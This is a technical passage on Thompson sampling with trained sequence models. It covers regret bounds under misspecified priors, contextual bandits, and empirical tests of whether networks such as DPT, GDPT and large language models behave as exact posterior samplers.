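*On the Prior Sensitivity of Thompson Sampling* (Liu and Li, 2016) relates regret to ρ, the prior probability of the true model. According to Cai and colleagues, it shows that total regret under a bad prior scales as the square root of T/ρ. With ρ at 1/T³ this would be T², but total regret can't exceed T when rewards lie between 0 and 1. The formula reaches that limit at ρ = 1/T, which is also the threshold below which an arm gets less than one expected play.

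*Bayesian Decision-Making under Misspecified Priors with Applications to Meta-Learning* (Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues, 2021) measures the error by the total variation distance between the priors. Cai and colleagues report that, for a class of algorithms that includes a variant of Thompson sampling, a distance of ε can add to the regret per step a term that grows in proportion to T. Their own bound adds a term that doesn't depend on T when the KL divergence between the priors is ε.

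The bounds use different measures, so neither is better in every case. Suppose one arm in a thousand is of a kind that has zero probability under the model's prior. The total variation distance can then be as small as 0.001, but the KL divergence between the priors is infinite, so a bound that depends on it gives no guarantee. Corollary 7 may still give one, because the excess loss can be finite. When the priors are close in KL divergence, however, the penalty from Cai and colleagues stays bounded over horizons at which a term proportional to T would be useless.

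Wen, Osband and colleagues proved a similar-looking regret bound in *From Predictions to Decisions*. Cai and colleagues note that it covers only binary outcomes and requires a particular KL divergence, conditional on the history, to be small. They doubt that training a model to a low validation loss would make that divergence small. In Corollary 7, the only measure of the model's quality is how far the loss that training reduces exceeds its minimum.

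### When each choice comes with new information

At NeurIPS 2025, Zhang and colleagues published a bound of the same form for contextual problems, where the agent sees details about each reader before choosing an article. At each step, the agent follows the policy that best fits its completed data.

The theorem assumes that earlier outcomes don't affect which readers arrive later, and that the agent knows the distribution of readers' details. It also assumes the weaker forms of exchangeability and independence that account for those details.

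Here the loss is already a sum over all the arms. Write L for the excess of that summed loss, and $\pi^*(X_{1:T})$ for the list of actions that the best-fitting policy would give to the T actual readers. Then the regret per step against that policy is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{|\mathcal{A}|\, H\big(\pi^*(X_{1:T}) \mid Z, X_{1:T}\big)}{2T}} + \sqrt{2L}.$$

In the same notation, the penalty in Corollary 7 is the square root of L/2, which is half as large. With ten arms and 500 steps, the contextual penalty is therefore below 1 only if the excess loss is under 0.0001 nats per prediction, a quarter of the earlier limit.

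The factor comes from a different proof. Fix a step and a history. Let $p_a$ be the probability that the best-fitting policy takes action a, and $q_a$ the probability that the agent does. Let $m_a$ be the expected reward of action a, and $m_a^*$ its expected reward given that the best-fitting policy takes it. The expected regret at that step is

$$\sum_a \left(p_a m_a^* - q_a m_a\right) = \sum_a \sqrt{p_a q_a}\,(m_a^* - m_a) + \sum_a \left(\sqrt{p_a} - \sqrt{q_a}\right)\left(\sqrt{p_a}\, m_a^* + \sqrt{q_a}\, m_a\right).$$

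The sum with the product $p_a q_a$ leads to the information-theoretic term, as in the proof for exact Thompson sampling. The other sum is zero if the agent matches the policy's probabilities exactly. Otherwise, since rewards lie between 0 and 1, it is at most the sum of the differences $|p_a - q_a|$, which is twice the total variation distance. By Pinsker's inequality, that is at most the square root of twice the KL divergence between the two distributions of actions. The expected divergence is at most L, for the same reasons as in Proposition 2. (A lemma in the paper prints an extra factor of |𝒜| at this point, which the theorem neither uses nor needs.)

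This argument does not require regret in a single run to be positive. For a problem without readers' details, it gives the doubled penalty that the correction to Proposition 3 allows for.

The entropy in the leading term depends on how flexible the policy class is. Zhang and colleagues bound it for two actions by counting the different lists of actions that the class can produce for T readers. The count depends on the class's VC dimension, the largest number of readers to whom its policies can assign actions in every possible combination. If the VC dimension is d, the Sauer–Shelah lemma limits the number of lists to

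$$\sum_{i=0}^{d} \binom{T}{i},$$

and the entropy can't exceed the log of this number, which grows like d log T.

Suppose a site shows one article to readers above some age and another to everyone else, and only the cut-off is unknown. This class of policies has a VC dimension of 1, so for 500 readers it can produce at most 501 lists of assignments. The entropy is then at most log 501, or 6.2 nats, and the leading term is at most 0.11. If the policy could assign the articles in any pattern, the entropy could reach 500 log 2, or 347 nats, and the leading term 0.83. The more flexible policy may earn more once fitted, but the agent has to learn more to match it.

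The penalty for an imperfect model is the same for both classes because L does not depend on the policy class. A designer can impose a budget or a fairness rule on the fitted policy without retraining the sequence model, and the bound then measures regret against the best-fitting policy that satisfies the constraint.

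## Whether trained networks behave as posterior samplers

Only experiments can show how close a trained network comes to sampling from the posterior. Some networks earn nearly the same reward as an exact Thompson sampler, but networks almost always fail tests for properties that every exact posterior sampler must have. Both results can hold because a network can fail such a test by a margin that hardly affects its choices.

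### A synthetic problem with a known posterior

The synthetic experiment by Cai and colleagues has ten arms per problem. Each arm's prior information is two numbers, which set the parameters of two Beta distributions. The arm's success rate comes from one or the other with equal probability. For an arm with average numbers, the two distributions have means of about 0.07 and 0.93. The prior information therefore indicates that such an arm is probably either very bad or very good, but not which.

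The researchers trained a small neural network on sequences of up to 500 outcomes from each of 2,500 arms. Its inputs were the arm's two numbers, its share of successes so far, and a number indicating how many outcomes that share is based on. The training data contained no success rates. They compared the resulting agent with an oracle, a Thompson sampler that was given the true distributions and calculated the posterior exactly.

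Over 500 repetitions, the oracle had the lowest average regret, and the agent with the trained network did nearly as well. Methods that assumed a single-peaked prior had higher regret but did better than UCB, a standard algorithm that plays the arm with the highest optimistic estimate.

Cai and colleagues also tested the generated rows directly. For each of 1,000 arms not used in training, they generated 250 rows from the prior information alone and formed intervals from the quantiles of the row averages. If the rows are posterior samples, a 90% interval should contain the true average for about 90% of arms. The trained network nearly matched the oracle in both this coverage and interval width. The width matters because a model that ignored the prior information could also achieve the right coverage with wider intervals.

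This is good evidence that the network learned roughly the right posterior for each arm, but the test can't detect small errors. With 1,000 arms, the measured coverage of a 90% interval has a standard error of about one percentage point. Coverage is also an average, so a model could make some intervals too wide and others too narrow without changing the average. Results were similar when the researchers gave the network some real outcomes first, which is closer to what an agent needs partway through a problem.

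In the same setting, Cai and colleagues compared the agent that predicts outcomes with a DPT-style network that predicts the best action, using nearly the same architecture and training procedure for both. Their regret differed little with 2,500 training arms, but the agent that predicts outcomes did much better with only 25. The researchers suggest that a best-action label contains less information than the rewards, because it shows which arm is better but not by how much.

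### News headlines

In the news-recommendation experiment, the prior information is an article's headline. Cai and colleagues used about 11,000 articles and held out 2,280 of them from training. Their network included DistilBERT, a small language model, which they fine-tuned together with the rest of the network. They simulated the clicks, as described earlier.

All the sequence models achieved the intended coverage on the held-out articles. One model received only the article's category, such as "politics" or "sports", and its intervals were slightly wider than those of the models that read the headlines. Models with different information can all achieve the intended coverage because each can approximate the posterior for the information it receives.

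An ensemble of 50 networks had very poor coverage. Cai and colleagues explain that an ensemble measures the wrong uncertainty. Suppose articles with a certain kind of headline have an average click rate of 0.5, but individual articles range from 0.3 to 0.7. With enough training data, all 50 networks will predict about the same rate, 0.5, even though the particular article's rate is unknown. The click rate does vary between generated rows, because early generated clicks raise the predicted chance of later ones. A variant of the ensemble with added random networks had roughly the right coverage, but only after the researchers tuned the amount of added randomness.

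With ten articles per problem and 500 repetitions, the agents that read headlines had the lowest regret, but it was only modestly lower than that of an ordinary Thompson sampler with a uniform prior and no headlines. Their low regret is therefore weak evidence about the quality of the learned prior.

### Martingale tests on language models

For most trained models, nobody can calculate the exact posterior, but researchers can still test for properties that a posterior sampler would have. In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) tested whether language models have the martingale property when they continue a list of numbers. An exchangeable model has this property, so after 50 coin tosses it predicts the same chance of heads for toss 51 as for toss 150, averaged over the possible outcomes in between.

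The researchers gave each model 50 tosses from a coin with a success rate of 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7 and had it generate many continuations. They checked whether the average outcome drifted along the continuation. They also checked whether each generated outcome was as strongly related to distant outcomes as to the next one, as it should be for a coin with a fixed unknown rate. For comparison, they ran the same procedure on a Bayesian model with a uniform prior.

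With continuations of 25 tosses, most models stayed within the range expected for the Bayesian model. The main exception was GPT-4, for coins with rates of 0.3 and 0.5. The models deviated more often with 100 tosses. In a test with normally distributed numbers, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly deviated. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both deviated when the data were short descriptions of patients' symptoms and diagnoses.

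Falck and colleagues expected some failures on long continuations because small errors accumulate. If a model has a 1% chance of leaving the pattern at each step, it has a 22% chance of doing so within 25 steps and a 63% chance within 100. They therefore focused on short continuations and removed outliers.

They also measured how quickly the models' uncertainty shrank as the number of observed tosses grew. For Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5, it shrank more slowly than for a Bayesian model, and GPT-3.5 was overconfident after only a few tosses. If an agent used these continuations for Thompson sampling, overconfidence would make it explore too little at first, and uncertainty that shrank too slowly would later make it explore too much.

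All the tested models date from 2023 or earlier, so the results are weak evidence about current ones. They also don't contradict the result about exact minimisers, because these models were trained on text rather than on a task distribution of coins. Even a perfect model of text could fail the test. In the earlier news story example, every reader clicks at first, but the story then has an even chance of going stale. A perfect model predicts a click with probability 1 at step 1 and 1/2 at step 2, so it lacks the property that Falck and colleagues tested. If similar patterns occur in text, a model that has learned them may predict that a list of numbers will drift.

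### Two conditions for a posterior sampler

Chen and colleagues applied this approach to networks trained specifically for bandit problems. Under their broad definition, a posterior sampler has some prior over the latent parameters, which doesn't have to match the task distribution, and some fixed rule for turning a sampled parameter into an action. Its action probabilities average that rule over the posterior. A Thompson sampler is the special case in which the rule always picks the best arm for the sampled parameter.

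A posterior sampler must give the same action probabilities after any two histories with the same sufficient statistic, because those histories lead to the same posterior. A sufficient statistic is a summary of the history that contains all its information about the latent parameters. Examples are the numbers of heads and tails for a coin, or the number of plays and total reward of each arm when rewards are normally distributed with known noise.

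The researchers changed histories in two ways that preserve this statistic. They either sorted the action-reward pairs from lowest to highest reward or replaced each arm's rewards with new ones that had the same average. For arms with rewards of 0 or 1, they used only sorting.

The other condition is the martingale property, applied to action probabilities. If a posterior sampler plays arm 1 with probability 0.6 now and generates ten more steps from its own posterior predictive distribution, its probability of playing arm 1 after those steps must average 0.6 over the possible continuations.

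The martingale test needs generated rewards, so it applies only to DPT′ and GDPT, the two variants of DPT with a reward output. All three models were small four-layer transformers, trained on either 80,000 or 800,000 tasks depending on the type of bandit. The tests covered five arms with normally distributed rewards, five arms with rewards of 0 or 1, and linear bandits with ten arms and two features. The table gives the number of tests in which Chen and colleagues rejected, at the 5% level, the hypothesis that the condition holds on average.

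| Model | What it predicts | Training histories | Sufficient-statistic tests rejected | Martingale tests rejected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DPT | The best arm | Random play, or Thompson sampling in linear bandits | 56 of 56 | Not applicable |
| DPT′ | The best arm and its reward | The same as for DPT | 56 of 56 | 80 of 80 |
| GDPT | The next arm and reward in the history | Thompson sampling | 56 of 56 | 78 of 80 |

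Each sufficient-statistic test used 5,000 tasks, each with its own history, while each martingale test used 5,000 continuations of a single history. The two tests that did not reject were both for GDPT on arms with rewards of 0 or 1, with p-values of 0.099 and 0.094. Five more tests in that group of 15 had p-values between 0.01 and 0.05, so they would not count as rejections after a standard correction for the number of tests. Most of the other p-values were extremely small, and many were below 10⁻³⁰⁰.

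DPT′ and GDPT could still choose well. In bandits with normally distributed rewards, GDPT's regret closely followed that of Thompson sampling. When choosing actions based on a fixed dataset, DPT′ lost only slightly more reward than Thompson sampling. Chen and colleagues conclude that performance close to Thompson sampling doesn't show that a network is a posterior sampler.

### What the p-values measure

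That conclusion is correct, but the p-values don't show how far the networks are from posterior sampling. The test statistic is

$$T^2 = N\, \bar{d}^{\top} S^{-1} \bar{d},$$

where N is the number of pairs of action distributions, $\bar{d}$ is their average difference and S is the covariance of the differences. (The calculation leaves out one arm, because the differences always sum to zero.) With the size of the average difference held fixed, the statistic grows in proportion to N.

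For five arms and 5,000 pairs, a p-value of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ corresponds to an average difference of only about 0.31 standard deviations. If the differences in an arm's probability have a standard deviation of one percentage point, the average difference is about 0.3 points. With 50,000 pairs, the same average difference would give a p-value of about 10⁻¹⁰²⁰, although the network would be no further from the posterior.

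The test can also miss large errors. If a change to the history raises an arm's probability by 0.2 in half of the tasks and lowers it by 0.2 in the other half, the average difference is zero.

The total variation distance between the network's action probabilities and those of Thompson sampling better measures how large the difference is. For rewards between 0 and 1, a distance of 0.03 after a given history can change the expected next reward by at most 0.03. Chen and colleagues plot this distance, but in the text they say only that it remained positive for DPT′ and GDPT on fixed datasets with normally distributed rewards, which could mean a large or negligible distance. The earlier coin model with the wrong prior had a distance of 0.033 after one success and raised regret by only 0.002 per step.

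Even a model with the lowest possible predictive loss could be a nonzero distance from the comparison sampler if that sampler assumed normally distributed means, as Lee and colleagues' did.

The altered histories were also very unusual. For example, 25 successes in 50 coin tosses can come in about 126 trillion orders, and sorting always produces the one with all 25 failures first. The researchers also gave the replacement rewards uniform noise with nearly twice the standard deviation of the real noise. An exact minimiser would still give the right action probabilities after these histories, since all of them are possible. But training puts almost no weight on them, so a network with a tiny excess loss can be badly wrong about them. An agent is also very unlikely to meet such a history, so these errors would barely affect its regret.

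Passing the tests wouldn't show that a network chooses well, either. An agent that picks arms uniformly at random passes both tests, because its action probabilities never change. An exact Thompson sampler with a terrible prior, such as the earlier one that neglects risky arms, also passes. We can therefore use the tests to show that a network isn't exact, but not to rank networks by how much reward they will earn.

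### The martingale test and DPT′

The martingale test has a more serious problem for DPT′, because even an exact minimiser of the DPT′ loss would fail it. The training histories are compliant, so the choice of arm in them is no further evidence about the task. But when DPT′ generates a continuation, it adds rewards typical of a best arm and then conditions on them as if the arm had been chosen without knowledge of the task.

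Suppose there are two equally likely worlds. Arm 1 succeeds with probability 0.9 in world 1 and 0.2 in world 2, while arm 2 succeeds with probability 0.5 in both. Arm 1 is best in world 1 and arm 2 is best in world 2, so an exact minimiser first generates arm 1 with probability 0.5. If it generates arm 1, it then generates a success with probability 0.9, because arm 1 is best only in world 1.

| Generated arm and reward | Probability | Arm 1's probability afterwards |
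| --- | --- | --- |
| Arm 1, success | 0.45 | 0.818 |
| Arm 1, failure | 0.05 | 0.111 |
| Arm 2, either result | 0.50 | 0.500 |

The probabilities in the last column are correct for real data. After a real success on arm 1, for example, world 1 has probability 0.9/(0.9 + 0.2) = 0.818. But their average over the generated data is 0.62, not 0.50. If the model keeps generating, arm 1's probability approaches 1, because every generated reward for arm 1 comes from the world where that arm is best.

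The correct chance of success for arm 1 is 0.55, the average over both worlds. With that value, the average in the last column is exactly 0.50, so the error is in the generated rewards, not in the action probabilities.

This calculation assumes that the reward output depends on the sampled arm. Chen and colleagues say that the reward output mirrors the action output in structure, but they don't say whether it receives the sampled arm. If it doesn't, an exact minimiser generates a success with probability 0.7 for either arm, which is the average over the best arms in the two worlds. Arm 1's probability then moves from 0.50 to 0.55 on average, so the model still fails.

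Chen and colleagues' martingale condition requires continuations generated from the model's own posterior predictive distribution. They state that DPT′ can generate these, but the two-world example shows that this isn't true in general. The 80 martingale rejections for DPT′ are therefore not evidence that it differs from an exact minimiser. The sufficient-statistic rejections don't have this problem, because DPT′ doesn't generate anything in those tests.

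One remedy would be to train the reward output to predict the reward of any given arm. The model could then choose an arm from its action probabilities and generate an ordinary reward for it. A model that exactly minimises the loss would then pass the test.

### How far the objection applies to GDPT

GDPT learns from whole histories produced by a Thompson sampler. The sampler chooses each arm using only the earlier history, and the reward comes from that arm whether or not it is the best. So in the two-world example, an exact minimiser that takes the sampled arm into account generates a success on arm 1 with probability 0.55, and arm 1's probability stays at 0.50 on average.

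Other details could still make an exact copy fail. If the reward output doesn't receive the sampled arm, it generates a success with probability 0.525 for both arms, and arm 1's probability falls to 0.491 on average. 5,000 continuations might be enough to detect this small change.

The reward outputs also produce normal distributions, and Chen and colleagues mention no exception for arms whose rewards are always 0 or 1. For those arms, a normal distribution would generate rewards such as 0.37, which never occur in the training histories. The loss doesn't determine what the model predicts after such a reward.

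For arms with normally distributed rewards, the source sampler's prior matters. If it doesn't match the task distribution, a network that perfectly copies both the sampler's actions and the real rewards can violate the martingale property. For example, a sampler might draw θ for arm A from its posterior under a Beta(2, 2) prior when the coins' rates are actually uniformly distributed. After one success, it plays A with probability 0.688. After one more real toss, this probability averages 0.708, because successes are more common than the Beta(2, 2) prior implies.

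Linear bandits are the fairest setting for the martingale test of GDPT. The latent weights and the noise are both normally distributed, so the correct prediction for a given arm's next reward is also normal. If the source sampler used the right prior and the reward output received the sampled arm, an exact minimiser would pass. GDPT failed all 20 tests in this setting, with p-values from about 5 × 10⁻⁴ to below 10⁻³⁰⁰. Under those assumptions, the trained GDPT isn't an exact posterior sampler, even on continuations it generated itself.

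Chen and colleagues cite Wakayama and Suzuki (2025) on how quickly the errors shrink with more data or larger networks. Wakayama and Suzuki bound the gap between a trained transformer's prediction error and that of an ideal Bayesian predictor, for a simplified transformer that pays equal attention to every example.

### Networks that ignore the order of the data

Sensitivity to the order of the history doesn't fully explain why DPT and DPT′ fail on arms with normally distributed rewards. Chen and colleagues eliminated this sensitivity by removing the information about each entry's position, letting every entry attend to every other one, and averaging the results. Sorting the history then made no difference, as the design guarantees, but all the tests with replaced rewards still rejected, as did all 30 martingale tests on DPT′.

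The researchers conclude that sensitivity to order isn't the main cause of the violations. The tests with replaced rewards support this conclusion, although those rewards were unusually noisy. The martingale tests don't support it, because even an exact minimiser of the DPT′ loss would fail them.

Mittal and colleagues give a better argument that ignoring the order of earlier outcomes isn't enough. Several transformer designs let all the earlier outcomes attend to one another, so reordering those outcomes doesn't change the next prediction. The prior-fitted networks of Müller and colleagues, which learn from datasets drawn from a chosen prior, work this way. Mittal and colleagues point out that ignoring the order of earlier outcomes doesn't make the whole sequence exchangeable.

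In their counterexample, a model generates three outcomes of 0 or 1. It gives 0 a probability of 1/3 for each of the first two, whatever happened before. For the third, it gives 0 a probability equal to the average of the first two. Swapping the first two outcomes never changes the third prediction. But suppose the first outcome is 1. The model predicts 0 for the second outcome with probability 1/3, while its probability of 0 for the third outcome, averaged over the second, is

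$$\tfrac{2}{3} \cdot 1 + \tfrac{1}{3} \cdot \tfrac{1}{2} = \tfrac{5}{6}.$$

The model therefore violates the martingale property. An agent using samples from such a model could conclude that an arm was about to change without any evidence for it in the data.

Mittal and colleagues also compared this kind of transformer with a standard one, in which each outcome can attend only to earlier ones. They used data from Gaussian processes (random smooth functions) with added noise. The two designs had similar losses on sequences no longer than those in training. On longer sequences the standard transformer did about 10% better, and it also learned up to 20% more efficiently.

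The standard design also takes much less computation to generate outcome tables. It can store its calculations for earlier outcomes and reuse them, so the work to generate T outcomes grows roughly as T². In the order-invariant design, each new outcome changes the calculations for all the earlier ones, so the work grows roughly as T³.

Agents can use prior-fitted networks without generating whole rows. According to Cai and colleagues, Tan and colleagues (2026) guide exploration with TabPFN, a prior-fitted network for tabular data. They estimate uncertainty by applying a version of the central limit theorem to subsamples of the data. The equivalence with exact Thompson sampling doesn't apply to this method, because the agent doesn't sample the missing outcomes.

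A designer can guarantee exchangeability by restricting the form of the predictions. One network in Cai and colleagues' experiments turns an arm's prior information into the two parameters of a Beta prior and then applies the Beta predictor given earlier. Its predictions therefore satisfy both conditions that Chen and colleagues tested. The more flexible network also ignores order, because it receives only the share of successes and the number of outcomes, but its design doesn't guarantee the martingale property.

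The flexible network nevertheless had much better coverage on the synthetic arms, because the restricted network sampled exactly from a posterior based on the wrong prior.
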